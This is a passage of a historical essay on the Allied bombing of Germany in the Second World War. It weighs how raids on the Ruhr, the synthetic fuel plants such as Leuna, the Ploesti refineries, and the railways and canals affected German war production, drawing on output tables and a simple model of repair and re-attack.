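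The seven firms also mainly built bombers, while the 1944 surge was in fighters. The economists do not claim that tanks or guns followed the same pattern. But other countries had similar booms. Streb and Vonyó (2014), in *Historical Economics of Wars in the 20th Century*, cite research showing that Boeing's managers in Seattle learned to build bombers faster with inexperienced workers, and that Japan increased aircraft output largely by using more suppliers. *Machine Tools and Mass Production* (2016) finds that metalworking output followed a very similar path in Germany and the United States between 1929 and 1944. German productivity grew more slowly than American productivity during the war.

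A rise of this kind was therefore not unique to Germany and did not need an exceptional minister. Aircraft output most likely rose because firms had built large plants and learned to use them before 1942, then received the workers, orders and materials to run them fully. Speer's main contribution was probably the priority his ministry gave these firms in 1944.

### The Ruhr raids of 1943

Output might have risen faster without the bombing, so its rise doesn't show that bombing had no effect. If an industry would have tripled its output but only doubled it because of bombing, it has lost a third of what it would have made, even if its output rose every year. The Survey estimated lost aircraft production by comparing actual output with official plans. Another test is whether growth slowed when the bombing became heavier.

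Tooze argues that bombing held back German war production in 1943. From March to July that year, Bomber Command dropped 34,000 tons of bombs on the cities of the Ruhr, Europe's largest producer of coal and steel. According to HistoryNet's 2008 summary of his argument, production had been growing by 5.5 per cent a month, and Speer expected this to continue for at least another year. The raids left steel production 400,000 tons a month short of what the Germans needed, and the resulting shortage of steel parts held up factories far from the Ruhr.

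Even at the height of the campaign, the British aimed no more than half of their raids at the Ruhr. They moved on to Hamburg in July and Berlin in November. Tooze calls the shift a tragic mistake because the bombers left just as they were succeeding.

Wagenführ's figures allow a check on this account. The index for weapons covers guns and small arms, but not tanks or ammunition.

| Month | All armaments | Weapons | Aircraft |
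|---|---|---|---|
| March 1943 | 216 | 216 | 205 |
| May 1943 | 232 | 235 | 211 |
| August 1943 | 224 | 240 | 228 |
| December 1943 | 222 | 280 | 186 |
| February 1944 | 231 | 284 | 186 |
| July 1944 | 322 | 384 | 367 |
| December 1944 | 263 | 408 | 224 |

Total output was no higher in February 1944 than in May 1943. If it had grown from March 1943 at even half the earlier rate, it would have reached about 290 by February instead of 231. Weapons output fits Tooze's explanation for the summer, because it hardly grew between May and August, then rose again after the bombers left the Ruhr and by December was 30 per cent higher than in March.

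Aircraft output fell by 18 per cent between August and December, which kept total output down in the autumn. During those months American bombers were attacking the aircraft plants and firms were moving work out of them. The Ruhr raids may therefore have stopped growth for about four months, but they are unlikely to have caused the whole nine-month pause.

The Bombing Survey judged in 1945 that city raids had little effect on war production until the autumn of 1944. It based this partly on how quickly the ten cities it studied had recovered. But a study of bombed cities could easily miss the effect Tooze describes, since a shortage of Ruhr steel would also have held up factories in places that had never been bombed. The Survey also cited a continued rise in total production, which it accepted did not settle the matter, but production did not rise in the nine months after May 1943.

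### Resources diverted to air defence

The index also does not show the resources that bombing forced the Germans to devote to defence. After the raids of 1943 they decided to concentrate on fighters, so part of the record output of 1944 was a response to the bombing. The index counted a fighter built to defend a factory the same way as a bomber built to attack the Red Army, and it left out the labour used to repair plants, move them or dig tunnels for them.

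Fighters rose from about 7 per cent of all armaments output in December 1942 to nearly 30 per cent in December 1944, on the rough assumption that aircraft made up 40 per cent of the total throughout. Some of these fighters served at the front, so not all of the increase was a response to the bombing. These figures exclude anti-aircraft guns and their ammunition, which would add to the output diverted by the bombing.

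O'Brien argues that air and sea power decided the war by destroying more than half of Axis equipment before it reached the battlefield. A 2015 Times Higher Education review of his book, *How the War Was Won*, accepts much of this argument. It says the Soviet armies would have faced formidable opposition in 1944 and 1945 if the Luftwaffe had not needed nearly all its effective aircraft to defend Germany.

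O'Brien challenged the more common view that the Red Army broke German power while the western Allies played a fairly modest part. From Balloons to Drones' *#BookReview* identifies that view as one of the main themes of Overy's *Why the Allies Won*. One objection to O'Brien is that counting aircraft, ships and guns leaves out soldiers, and Germany lost far more of them in the east. The value of the diverted aircraft also depends on whether Germany could have used them elsewhere. Several thousand more fighters on the eastern front would have needed pilots and fuel, and by the summer of 1944 the Luftwaffe was short of both.

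The Allies also committed large resources to forcing this diversion. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces, and the United States 35 per cent. But Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union together built 127,300 combat aircraft in 1944, against Germany's 34,100. They could therefore sustain a bombing campaign even if it took more resources from them than from Germany.

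## Repair and renewed attack at Leuna and the other fuel plants

By the summer of 1944 the Luftwaffe was running short of fuel because American bombers had begun attacking the synthetic fuel plants on 12 May. German crews repaired these plants as quickly as others had repaired the aircraft factories. But the bombers kept coming back before the repairs were complete, and the plants were too large and too tightly connected to move. According to the Bombing Survey, the plants' output fell from an average of 316,000 tons of fuel a month when the attacks began to 17,000 tons in September.

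### How a synthetic fuel plant worked

Germany had little oil but plenty of coal, and it made most of its synthetic fuel from coal and coal tar by a process called hydrogenation. *Fueling the Third Reich* (Krammer, 1978) describes how a plant mixed coal into a slurry and pumped it into a reactor with huge quantities of hydrogen. At 400 to 600°C and 200 to 700 times normal air pressure, a catalyst helped the hydrogen combine with the coal to form liquid fuel. The plant made its own hydrogen from steam and coal or coke.

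The Fischer-Tropsch process, a rival to hydrogenation, worked at much lower pressure but produced poor petrol. The British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee's *Synthetic Oil Production in Germany* (1946) includes production figures that Dr Bütefisch, a director of the chemical company IG Farben, gave to British interrogators. By his count, hydrogenation supplied 3.4 million tons of oil products in 1943, and Fischer-Tropsch plants only 430,000 tons. Hydrogenation plants also made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel.

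The largest plant was IG Farben's works at Leuna, in central Germany. The Bombing Survey's Oil Division inspected it after the war, and a blog post, *The How and Why Air Attacks Crippled the German Oil-Chemical Industry* (2012), reproduces part of the division's report. Leuna covered 757 acres, roughly ten times the area within 1,000 feet of a bomber's aiming point, and employed about 33,000 people. Its 65 generators turned coke and coal into gas. Other equipment removed the sulphur, and 139 converters adjusted the gas mixture. Compressors then raised the pressure and sent the gas to thick-walled steel reactors.

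Leuna was harder to disperse than an aircraft firm, which could make a wing in one town and send it by train to another. Leuna's stages passed gas to one another continuously through pipes and shared supplies of steam, water and electricity. To disperse the work, the Germans would have had to build complete smaller plants, each with its own gasworks, compressors and power. The heavy high-pressure equipment took months to replace even at an existing site.

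Having many identical units gave Leuna some protection. If a bomb destroyed six of the 65 gas generators, the plant lost only about 9 per cent of its capacity to make gas. But a break in a main water or steam line could stop all 65. The Oil Division found that broken pipes, sewers and cables were the main reason for Leuna's shutdowns. Concrete and brick walls protected the compressors so well that some survived 500-pound bombs exploding about a yard away.

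*The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, another chapter of the official American air history, instead attributes the plants' vulnerability to minor damage to critical parts of their machinery. The Oil Division's explanation is more convincing for Leuna, because its investigators had inspected the plant and had damage records from nearly every raid. It also explains why repairs were so quick, since crews could mend each pipe with ordinary labour and materials, although there were hundreds to mend.

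### Geilenberg's programme

Speer later said that a nightmare of more than two years came true with the attack of 12 May. A decree of 30 May appointed Edmund Geilenberg, who had directed the munitions industry, as Commissioner General for Emergency Measures. According to Krammer, it gave him almost unlimited powers to take labour and materials from other industries. He eventually had as many as 350,000 people, most of them forced labourers, repairing and dispersing the plants. In April 1943, the whole fuel industry had needed only about 137,000 people to run it.

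Geilenberg also tried to protect the plants with smoke screens, decoys and more anti-aircraft guns. Leuna had 500 to 600 guns by late summer, and bomber crews considered it the most dangerous target of the air war. On several of the first eight raids on Leuna, more bombs fell on decoy plants than on the real one.

Geilenberg's programme for new plants was less successful. Bütefisch recalled, without documents to hand, that it included four underground hydrogenation plants and 40 small plants for distilling crude oil, each of which would have handled 3,000 tons a month, or 120,000 tons in total. Geilenberg could disperse this simple refining fairly easily, but the small plants could not turn coal into petrol, and the fuel the Luftwaffe needed most still came from large hydrogenation plants. Allied intelligence had difficulty finding some of the small plants, but the dispersal and the underground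 building were incomplete when the war ended.

The official American history praises the programme's speed and efficiency, but Bütefisch told the British Intelligence Objectives Sub-Committee that delays in repairing the plants came mostly from shortages of materials caused by Geilenberg's "muddled priorities". Both accounts may be right. Leuna recovered fastest in July, when crews were mainly mending pipes and cables. Confusion over materials would have mattered more later, when they also had to repair boilers, generators and compressors.

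### The raids on Leuna

The plant's log records daily output as a percentage of normal and the weight of bombs that exploded inside the works. The table combines these figures with dates from the Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*.

| Raids | Bombs dropped (tons) | Exploded in the plant (tons) | Output beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May 1944 | 490 | 95 | 96% | Restarted in about 10 days |
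| 28 May | 133 | 41 | 8% | Restarted on 3 June, about 75% in early July |
| 7 July | 93 | 31 | 76% | Restarted in 2 days, 53% on 19 July |
| 20 July | 361 | 87 | 53% | Restarted in 3 days, 35% by 27 July |
| 28 and 29 July | 2,945 | 291 | 35% | Closed |
| Five raids, 24 August to 7 October | 2,023 | 208 | 0% | Restarted on 14 October |
| 2 and 8 November | 1,822 | 1 | 20% | 28% by 20 November |
| Six raids, 21 November to 12 December | 6,702 | 284 | 28% | Little or no output until late December |
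| 14 January 1945 | 2,413 | 260 | 15% | No output for at least two weeks |
| 4–5 April | 1,113 | 61 | 20% | Closed |

The 31 tons of bombs that exploded inside the plant on 7 July were enough to stop it. They broke the utility lines in 194 places.

The raids at the end of July did a different kind of damage, breaking the water lines in 410 places and the steam lines in at least 400. They also hit 17 turbogenerators, 12 boilers and some of the compressors. The coal conveyors for several boiler houses needed six to 14 weeks of repairs. Managers hoped to reach 20 per cent of capacity in 17 days, but the plant stayed shut for 11 weeks as further raids hit the waterworks and the gas generators. In September, preparing the plant for winter slowed the repairs further.

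The bombers wasted much of their effort in the autumn. On 7 October, 2 November and 8 November they dropped 2,100 tons of bombs, of which about two tons exploded in the works. Over the whole campaign, only 10.1 per cent of the bombs fell inside the plant. Commanders were so anxious to keep Leuna closed that they often sent crews in bad weather, when the crews were least likely to hit it.

The Allies attacked Leuna 22 times, flying 6,552 bomber sorties and dropping 18,328 tons of bombs. Its output averaged 9 per cent of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. The Bombing Survey attributes this saying to the repair crews: "Today we have finished rebuilding the plants and tomorrow the bombers will come again."

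The Oil Division thought Leuna was still basically sound and could have returned to 70 per cent of capacity in a few months. This was probably too optimistic. The estimates in the plant's log were nine months for such a recovery after the January raid, and ten months to reach 60 to 70 per cent after the last raid in April.

Other plants had similar histories. A raid on 20 June forced the synthetic plants at Magdeburg and Pölitz to close for extensive repairs. On 30 August Speer wrote to Hitler that new attacks had stopped Leuna, Brüx and Pölitz for some weeks, although they had only just started working again. The letter appears in *Strategic Bombing Campaign Impact on German Oil Production*, an online forum thread. Speer was either mistaken about Leuna's recovery or exaggerating it, since the plant's log shows no output in the weeks before the August raid. The works at Ludwigshafen-Oppau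 averaged about 30 per cent of capacity over four months of bombing and produced essentially nothing after 15 December.

### How the Allies timed their return

Allied staffs timed repeat attacks by following the plants' repairs in aerial photographs. They sent the bombers back as a plant approached full production, according to the Air University History Office's *WWII Allied 'Oil Plan' devastates German POL production*.

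The British had prepared for this well before the campaign. *BDA* (Ehlers, 2005), a dissertation on how the Allies assessed bomb damage, cites detailed British studies of the plants at Lützkendorf, Zeitz, Magdeburg and Brüx from the spring of 1942. In the summer of 1944 a Joint Oil Targets Committee in London began to evaluate the attacks and recommend priorities. It put hydrogenation plants first, ahead of crude-oil refineries. Before its weekly meetings, a committee in the Mediterranean sent it recommendations based on the latest damage reports.

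At Leuna, only the raid of 7 July closely matches this account of the timing. The plant was at 8 per cent of normal output when the bombers returned on 28 May, and it was already closed during most of the raids in August and September. The weather and other demands on the bombers also affected the dates. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic air forces in Europe, made fuel their main strategic target on 8 June, but the Eighth Air Force could spare only a few missions for it while supporting the armies in Normandy and attacking V-weapon sites. That helps explain why Leuna had 40 days to recover after the raid of 28 May.

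The Allies also decrypted many German radio messages, producing intelligence known as Ultra. Spaatz expected Ultra to show how fuel shortages were affecting German forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Twenty Missions in Hell*. After the May raids, it confirmed that the fuel plants were important and vulnerable, according to Fandom's *Oil campaign of World War II*. Ultra therefore helped to justify the campaign, but the use of photographs to decide when to attack a plant again is better documented.

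The Allies estimated German fuel production far more accurately than fighter production. In June 1944 analysts thought that about half of Germany's fuel production had been lost. The petroleum available to Germany had fallen from 927,000 tons in March to 472,000 in June, a drop of 49 per cent. The estimates must have been better partly because the synthetic plants were huge and mostly still in the same places. Before the campaign, Air Chief Marshal Arthur Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, had doubted that the plants were vulnerable because he presumed that the Germans had dispersed and protected them. The Germans had put up blast walls but had not dispersed the work.

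### A model of repair and re-attack

A simple calculation shows how the interval between raids affects a plant's output. Suppose that each raid closes the plant completely for d days. Output then rises by g percentage points a day until the next raid, which comes T days after the previous one. On a graph, the output between two raids forms a triangle with a base of T − d days and a height of g(T − d) points. Dividing the area of the triangle by T gives the average output:

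mean output = g(T − d)² / 2T

Leuna's recovery after 28 May provides values for d and g. The plant restarted after six days and was at about 75 per cent of capacity 34 days later, having gained 2.2 points a day. With these values, the model gives the following results:

| Days between raids | Average output | Output just before the next raid |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32% | 75% |
| 20 | 11% | 31% |
| 15 | 6% | 20% |
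| 10 | 2% | 9% |

Raiding the plant every 20 days instead of every 40 cuts average output by about two thirds. If more than about seven weeks pass between raids, the plant returns to full output and the formula no longer applies.

The 22 attacks on Leuna came about 15 or 16 days apart on average. For that interval, the model predicts an average output of 6 or 7 per cent, fairly close to the actual 9 per cent. The close match is partly luck, because the model's simplifications cause errors in both directions.

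The model assumes that raids are evenly spaced. If two successive gaps between raids are 20 days each, a plant's average output is 11 per cent. If the gaps are five and 35 days instead, its average output is 23 per cent, because the second raid comes while the plant is still closed and the next is five weeks later. The raids on Leuna were very unevenly spaced, which helped the plant. Some also missed, whereas the model assumes that every raid succeeds.

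The model also assumes that the plant always recovers at the same rate, but Leuna recovered faster in July than in June. After the raid of 7 July it restarted in two days and gained about five percentage points a day, so it averaged roughly 23 per cent before the next raid. The model's standard values would have given an average of 4 per cent for the same 13-day gap.

Later, the accumulated damage made recovery much slower. After the raid of 14 January 1945, the bombers did not return for 80 days. At the previous June's rate of recovery, Leuna would have been back at full output in about seven weeks, but it had reached only 20 per cent when they returned in April. The *Summary Report* describes output as steady at about 15 per cent from January until nearly the end of the war. The log, which is better evidence, shows that output stopped after the January raid and then partly recovered.

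If output rose at a constant rate between the dates in the log, Leuna averaged a little over 20 per cent in the 11 weeks before the heavy raids of 28 and 29 July. It produced nothing for the next 11 weeks. More than half of its output after 12 May therefore probably came from those first 11 weeks, when bombers attacked it only four times.

The synthetic rubber plant at Hüls, north of Essen, shows how a plant could recover when no effective raid followed the first. On 22 June 1943 American bombers put about 89 tons of explosives inside the plant, nearly as much as in the first raid on Leuna. No other raid on Hüls was effective until March 1945. The plant closed for a month, then reached 36 per cent of capacity after 40 days, 72 per cent after three and a half months, and full production in six or seven months. It lost roughly 80 days' output, spread over half a year.

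### Fuel for aircraft and tanks

Germany had unusually large fuel stocks when the attacks began. By September 1943 the Germans were making more aviation fuel than they used, and by May 1944 their stocks of it were the highest of the war, according to 429sqn.ca's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*. They had saved some of this fuel by cutting flying training. Krammer puts total stocks of petrol, aviation fuel and diesel at 1,372,000 tons in April 1944, or about three months' supply.

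From May, Germany used more fuel than it produced. Synthetic fuel output fell to 107,000 tons in June, a third of its earlier level. The synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel dropped from 175,000 tons in April to 30,000 in July and 5,000 in September. Germany's fuel stocks lasted about six months because the plants still produced some fuel and the armed forces rationed it. Output recovered a little in November and December, but never came near its earlier level.

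The Luftwaffe had already cut pilot training and now had to cut it again, even though it needed to replace the pilots it had lost in the spring. In August it reduced the time for running in new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour. Badly trained pilots and grounded fighters could do less to protect the fuel plants, and each successful raid left the Luftwaffe with even less fuel.

Fuel shortages also slowed the army's tank divisions during the summer. In October Speer saw a column of 150 army trucks, each with four oxen harnessed to it. By mid-November no petrol vehicle could move on the western front without a trip label signed by the area's commanding general. In December the Germans attacked through the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied supplies. They failed to capture them and lost many tank units when the fuel ran out. The Bombing Survey reports that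 early in 1945 the Germans massed 1,200 tanks against the Soviet bridgehead at Baranov, on the Vistula, but the tanks could not move for lack of petrol and were overrun.

Krammer argues that the main cause of these shortages was not lost production but the collapse of transport, which kept fuel from reaching the front. He cites postwar estimates that bombing destroyed only 13 per cent of productive capacity. But a plant can retain most of its capacity and still produce nothing while its water pipes are broken, as happened at Leuna.

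Bütefisch also thought that damage to transport had only a secondary effect on fuel production, except in the Ruhr, where it hampered the Scholven and Gelsenberg plants. Even railway tank wagons became plentiful, because the retreat in Russia had shortened their journeys. His evidence concerns the plants rather than deliveries to the front, so Krammer may be right that transport problems made the army's shortages worse. But they cannot explain why the plants' output fell by 95 per cent between spring and September.

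Keeping output this low took 651 Allied attacks on oil targets and 208,566 tons of bombs between May 1944 and May 1945, according to the Air University History Office. About 9 per cent of that tonnage fell on Leuna, one and a half times as much as the Allies dropped on the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt.

### Nitrogen, methanol and rubber

The same works supplied much of Germany's chemical industry. Hydrogenation and ammonia production both need hydrogen at high pressure, so the plants shared gasworks, compressors and utilities. Ammonia was the source of nitrogen for fertiliser and explosives. In 1943 Leuna made 21,000 tons of nitrogen a month, about a third of Germany's synthetic supply. When raids on its fuel production cut the water and power, they also stopped nitrogen production, although nitrogen was not a priority target.

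National output of synthetic nitrogen fell from about 75,000 tons a month in early 1944 to about 20,000 by the end of the year. Farmers had been due 54 per cent of the supply for the 1943–44 crop year, which at the early 1944 rate left about 34,500 tons a month for explosives and all other uses. To soften the loss for these other users, the government first planned to cut the farmers' share to 25 per cent for the next year and then cancelled it altogether. But even with nothing going to farms, 20,000 tons was over 40 per cent less than the other users had been getting.

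Ammunition factories began stretching explosives with rock salt. Anti-aircraft crews received orders to fire only at aircraft attacking the places they were guarding, and only when sure of a hit. Methanol, needed to make TNT and other high explosives, became just as scarce, and the Germans eventually stopped producing the explosive hexogen. A few weeks before the end of the war, Speer sent nitrogen back to agriculture. He said he had decided the war was lost and wanted to protect the next harvest.

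The rubber plants also depended on the fuel plants. The largest rubber plant, at Schkopau, was never bombed but had to stop because it got its hydrogen from Leuna. Hüls used gas from the Scholven and Gelsenberg fuel plants and lost much of its output when raids damaged them. Its managers laid a pipeline from natural gas wells at Bentheim, but this supplied only 35 per cent of the gas the plant needed. They also moved two of its processing units to an underground site at Mettenheim in Bavaria, which had not started production when the war ended.

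By the end of 1944 Germany was making 2,000 tons of synthetic rubber a month, about a sixth of its wartime peak. Unlike fuel, rubber did not limit what the army could do before the war ended. It would have become critical only if the fighting had lasted longer.

### Ploesti

Romania was Germany's main source of natural oil. The refineries around Ploesti, together with Hungary's oilfields, supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel in 1943. Most of this went directly to the forces in the east, according to the British technical report *German Oil Production*.

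American bombers attacked Ploesti at low level on 1 August 1943 and suffered heavy losses. They cut its refining capacity from 9.2 million tons a year to 5.3 million. But the refineries had been producing only about 4.8 million, so those still working could in principle have matched that output. General Gerstenberg, who commanded the German air defences there, had also built a ring pipeline to carry crude oil from damaged refineries to intact ones. The bombers did not return for eight months, and deliveries to Germany kept rising until April 1944.

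The second campaign was much more persistent. Bombers based in Italy made about 20 attacks between April and August 1944. The Germans had about 40 minutes' warning, which gave them time to light hundreds of smoke pots and hide the refineries. On 10 June the Americans sent P-38 fighters to dive under the smoke with 1,000-pound bombs, but they lost 23 aircraft and only partly damaged three refineries. Heavy bombers then dropped their bombs blindly through the smoke.

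Even so, Ehlers calculates that the attacks reduced Ploesti's monthly capacity from 709,000 tons to 77,000. That was less than a fifth of the 400,000 tons a month the refineries had been producing, so they no longer had spare capacity to absorb the loss. Allied aircraft also dropped mines in the Danube, which carried much of the oil to Germany, and sank more than 200 barges. Speer told interrogators that the mines had done more harm than the attacks on the refineries.

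An Allied team that inspected Ploesti soon after its capture found that most of the lost production came from the weight of bombs spread across the refineries rather than from hits on vital equipment. The refineries could simplify their processes and keep making fuel of lower quality, so the team recommended aiming at the centre of a refinery and continuing the attacks for months.

Germany lost the oil completely when Soviet troops occupied the area in August 1944, regardless of the refineries' condition. Otherwise, German crews could have gone on repairing the refineries between raids, as they did at Leuna.

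## How the loss of railways and canals stopped dispersed industry

In September 1944, when the synthetic fuel plants were producing almost nothing, the Allies also moved German railways and waterways near the top of their target list. Trains carried about three quarters of Germany's freight, barges about a fifth, and road haulage less than 3 per cent. Firms that had split up their work to escape the bombers therefore had almost no other way to move goods when the trains and barges stopped. The freight shares come from *NATO Inland Transport as a Potential Rear-Area Target System* (Dews, 1980), a study for the American research institute RAND that draws mainly on the Bombing Survey's transport reports.

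### Why split production needed more transport

The parts for one Me 109 built by Erla, the Leipzig company, came from many places. From the winter of 1943–44, concentration camp prisoners made tailplanes for the firm at Johanngeorgenstadt and wings at Mülsen St. Micheln, according to Warbirds Resource Group's *Messerschmitt BF 109*. A production chart reproduced in *Air Power's Missed Opportunity* (McMorrow, 2018) shows such sections passing through several stores on their way to the final assembly halls. The places on the chart cover an area of about 100 miles by 100 miles, but almost half of the parts and subassemblies came from subcontractors, who may have been farther away. The engine came from Daimler-Benz or another firm building to its design. If it came from Genshagen, near Berlin, its crankshaft might already have travelled from the Goldfisch mine near Heidelberg.

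Workers could not finish an aircraft until every section had arrived. Suppose an assembly hall needs ten sections from ten places, and each delivery has a 95 per cent chance of being on time. If delays are independent, all ten arrive on time in about 60 per cent of cases. If the chance for each delivery drops to 80 per cent, that figure falls to about 11 per cent.

Stocks of parts lessen this effect, but McMorrow argues that reforms between 1942 and 1944 had reduced them. Factories had kept spare components on unused floor space, but managers came to want that space for production and scheduled parts to arrive when the assembly line needed them. The aircraft firms had also used up many of their reserves in the spring of 1944.

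Small consignments were harder to move than large ones. A mine could fill a whole train with coal for one destination, but a workshop sending out tail sections might fill only one or two freight cars, which railway staff then had to sort into a train with other traffic. Firms also had to circulate master jigs, which bombed workshops needed to check their replacement jigs. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's aircraft team found that transport problems sometimes prevented this.

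Weapons makers had the same problem. Rheinmetall-Borsig had split one gun-machining shop in Düsseldorf among 24 sites in Germany and occupied Poland. According to McMorrow, the Survey's ordnance investigators concluded that disrupted transport reduced weapons output more than direct attacks on the plants did.

The railways were already working less efficiently before the heavy raids. In June 1944 they had two thirds more freight cars than in June 1937 but loaded only 7 per cent more. The average journey had lengthened from 112 to 171 miles, and a car took ten days instead of five to become available for its next load. Dispersal was only one reason, since the railways also had to serve distant armies and conquered territory.

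### The canals and the Rhine

On 23 September 1944 bombers breached the Dortmund-Ems Canal at Ladbergen, north of Münster. The canal linked the Ruhr with the north coast and, through the Mittelland Canal, with central Germany. At Ladbergen it ran between earth banks well above the surrounding fields, so the escaping water widened the gap and drained the canal. Repairs took four weeks. On 21 November bombers breached the Mittelland Canal at nearby Gravenhorst and closed it for three weeks.

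The bombers then returned to one or both places every three or four weeks, which was about as long as recovery took. Leuna could resume production with part of its equipment working, but a canal could carry no through traffic until crews had closed the breach and refilled the canal. Except for very brief periods, the two canals stayed shut until the end of the war. Traffic through the Münster locks fell by nearly 90 per cent over the five months to February 1945.

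The Allies blocked the Rhine partly by luck. On 14 October a bomb set off German demolition charges on the suspension bridge at Cologne, and the bridge fell into the river. Salvage crews had still not cleared the channel when American troops arrived five months later. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* says that all shipments of coal by water to southern Germany stopped, but Dews notes that unusually high water let some vessels pass in late November and December. Even then, southbound traffic was at most 30 per cent of normal, including short trips that did not pass Cologne.

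Another accident put the canals out of use in March 1945, when stray bombs from a raid on a fuel works at Datteln drained the basin where five canals met. The Allies had never seriously tried to breach the basin's banks. The Survey concluded that a small tonnage of bombs on a few locks, a ship lift and a Rhine bridge could have stopped the main waterway traffic much earlier in the war. That seems plausible, since boats could not get round these structures, but the railways still had spare capacity in 1943 and could have taken over some of the traffic.

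### Why railway repair fell behind

The railways had many more alternative routes. The Essen division alone, in the central Ruhr, had 23 large marshalling yards, where staff sorted freight cars into trains. Heavy bombers attacked the yards because such large targets could be hit from high altitude, often in poor visibility. But repair crews could usually reopen a line through a bombed yard within a day, and other yards took over the sorting. Restoring most of a badly damaged yard took several weeks.

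Medium bombers and fighter-bombers attacked bridges and open track. Crews typically needed 1 to 3 days to repair a section of track, 3 to 10 for an underpass or tunnel, and 10 to 20 for a major bridge, though some bridges stayed out of use for months. The Münster division kept ten track-laying trains, each with 40 to 70 men, and other trains for repairing signals, telephones, bridges and locomotives. Its crews had had plenty of practice while the raids were still light.

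Locomotive losses did not stop the railways. Allied pilots claimed about 20 locomotives a day in late 1944 and more than 50 a day by February 1945, but crews could often repair them quickly. Germany owned 38,000 in June 1944, and it needed fewer as its territory shrank and its industries slowed.

The repair crews fell behind because breaks accumulated across the network. The number of lines closed at any time depends on how many the bombers cut each day and how long each repair takes. If they cut 30 lines a day and each repair takes two days, about 60 lines are closed at once. If they cut 40 a day and each repair takes four days, about 160 are closed, although the bombers are cutting only a third more lines each day.

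The railway's own records follow this pattern. Each day in October 1944, between 48 and 109 multiple-track lines had every track cut. The number changed little until February, when it rose to 200. Some repair materials had run short, and in the last two or three months of the war repair crews had more work than they could handle.

Damage to signals and telephones made the remaining lines harder to use. Replacing a bombed installation for controlling signals and switches took specialists three to ten days. By February 1945 connections with Berlin sometimes failed for three to five days, and near the end the railway used motorcycle riders to keep track of its trains. Trains that had not left within six hours of their scheduled time averaged 53 a day in June 1943, more than 1,000 in October 1944 and nearly 1,700 in December.

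The Survey thought the Allies should have cut more lines and bombed fewer yards, but it probably underrated the damage that bombing yards did to industry. Cutting lines was the better way to stop troop trains, which the railway made up in advance and could send straight through a damaged yard. Dispersed factories depended much more on the yards. A German official estimated that 93 per cent of delayed trains carried mixed freight that needed sorting, and that by the spring of 1945 bombing had reduced the railway's sorting capacity to about 40 per cent. However, the Survey could not separate the effects of the two kinds of attack, and Dews thinks cuts outside the yards caused most of the delays.

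### Which goods failed first

The number of freight cars loaded each week fell by three quarters in just over six months:

| Week | Freight cars loaded in Germany | Share of August level |
|---|---|---|
| Ending 19 August 1944 | 900,000 | 100% |
| Last week of October | 700,000 | 78% |
| Ending 23 December | 550,000 | 61% |
| Ending 3 March 1945 | 214,000 | 24% |

Bombing caused only part of this fall. Germany was also losing territory, including Upper Silesia, its second great coalfield, which Soviet troops overran in January 1945.

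Deliveries of goods that travelled in less than full trainloads failed first. These goods included components, finished products and the less bulky raw materials, and they had to pass through marshalling yards, which became increasingly difficult to do after the September and October raids. Total industrial output held up fairly well through November, presumably as firms used up their stocks, and then fell sharply in nearly all industries from December.

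Some dispersed industries lasted longer. Tank output stayed fairly high through February 1945. The aircraft industry built only 4 per cent fewer single-engine fighters in January 1945 than in July 1944. The loss of transport therefore took several months to stop assembly of these weapons, even though their parts came from many places.

Coal made up about 40 per cent of railway traffic and at first held up better than mixed freight. At the beginning of 1944 the Essen division, which handled most of the Ruhr's output, supplied an average of 21,400 freight cars a day for coal. The September raids reduced this to 12,000. Users within the Ruhr took most of that coal, so fewer than 6,000 cars a day can have carried coal to the rest of Germany. The number of coal cars supplied daily in the Ruhr fell to 9,000 in January 1945, and in February the Allies cut off the district almost completely.

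The railways ran on coal. Transport used 35 million of the 342 million tons in Germany's coal budget for 1943–44, according to Survey figures in Panzerworld's *Brown Coal Production*. As supplies ran short, the railways confiscated coal from the trains to fuel their locomotives, so even less reached the factories. Their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March some railway divisions in southern Germany had less than a day's supply, and locomotives stood idle.

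Power stations and steel mills were also vulnerable to the coal shortage. Coal generated about 80 per cent of Germany's electricity, and 12 of the country's 14 power regions depended mainly on it. In August 1944 the Allies captured French railway records in Paris that showed electricity output falling along with coal deliveries, and their analysts expected the same in Germany.

Steel production in the Ruhr fell by 80 per cent between June and December 1944. The Survey attributed this mainly to damage to transport and to supplies of power, gas and water, rather than damage to the furnaces. Monthly output across Germany and the occupied countries fell by 1.57 million tons between July and December, and lost territory accounted for 490,000 tons of that. But some industries still had ample stocks of steel when the war ended, so the steel shortage itself was not decisive.

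The armed forces had priority on the trains and felt the disruption later than the factories did. Couriers travelled with shipments of tanks so that they could get off a delayed train and report where it was. On 15 March 1945 Speer warned Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

### Oil or transport

The Survey called the attack on transport "the decisive blow that completely disorganized the German economy". The historian Alfred Mierzejewski reaches a similar conclusion from a study of the national railway, *The Collapse of the German War Economy, 1944-1945* (2007). He argues that German industry depended to an extraordinary degree on receiving enough coal on time. Most of the hard coal came from the Ruhr and Upper Silesia, far from many of its users, and the railways moved about 90 per cent of it. Late in 1944 Tedder, the deputy supreme commander, helped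 the Allied commanders agree to attack transport. The raids then cut the factories off from the mines, so even factories with intact buildings and machines could no longer operate.

The rival view is that the loss of oil was enough to defeat Germany. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces a postwar interrogation in which a German witness said that attacks on the chemical industry, which included the synthetic fuel plants, could have left Germany defenceless without any ground operations.

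The timing is better evidence for the importance of oil. Synthetic fuel output had already collapsed by September, when the heavy attacks on German transport were only beginning. The *Summary Report* also concedes that the full effects of the economic collapse had not reached the front when the Allied armies broke through.

Transport did cause the army trouble before then. Moving a tank division from the eastern front to the west took ten days early in 1944 and 20 to 30 days by October. The railways still assembled the forces for the Ardennes offensive in December, but about two weeks late. According to *Autumn Assault On Germany* in *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, that offensive set Allied plans back by at least six weeks.

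Attacks on oil therefore probably did more to immobilise the armed forces, and attacks on transport did more to stop the factories, which ran mainly on coal. The two campaigns also reinforced each other, because the army had too little fuel to replace the missing trains with trucks.

For aircraft production, the evidence is less clear. The *Summary Report* says that the fuel shortage virtually ended production of everything except jets in January 1945, but the aircraft team's output figures for that month show that the collapse must have come later. The team blamed both transport and fuel. It judged that dispersal "eventually defeated its own purpose because it was entirely dependent on transport".

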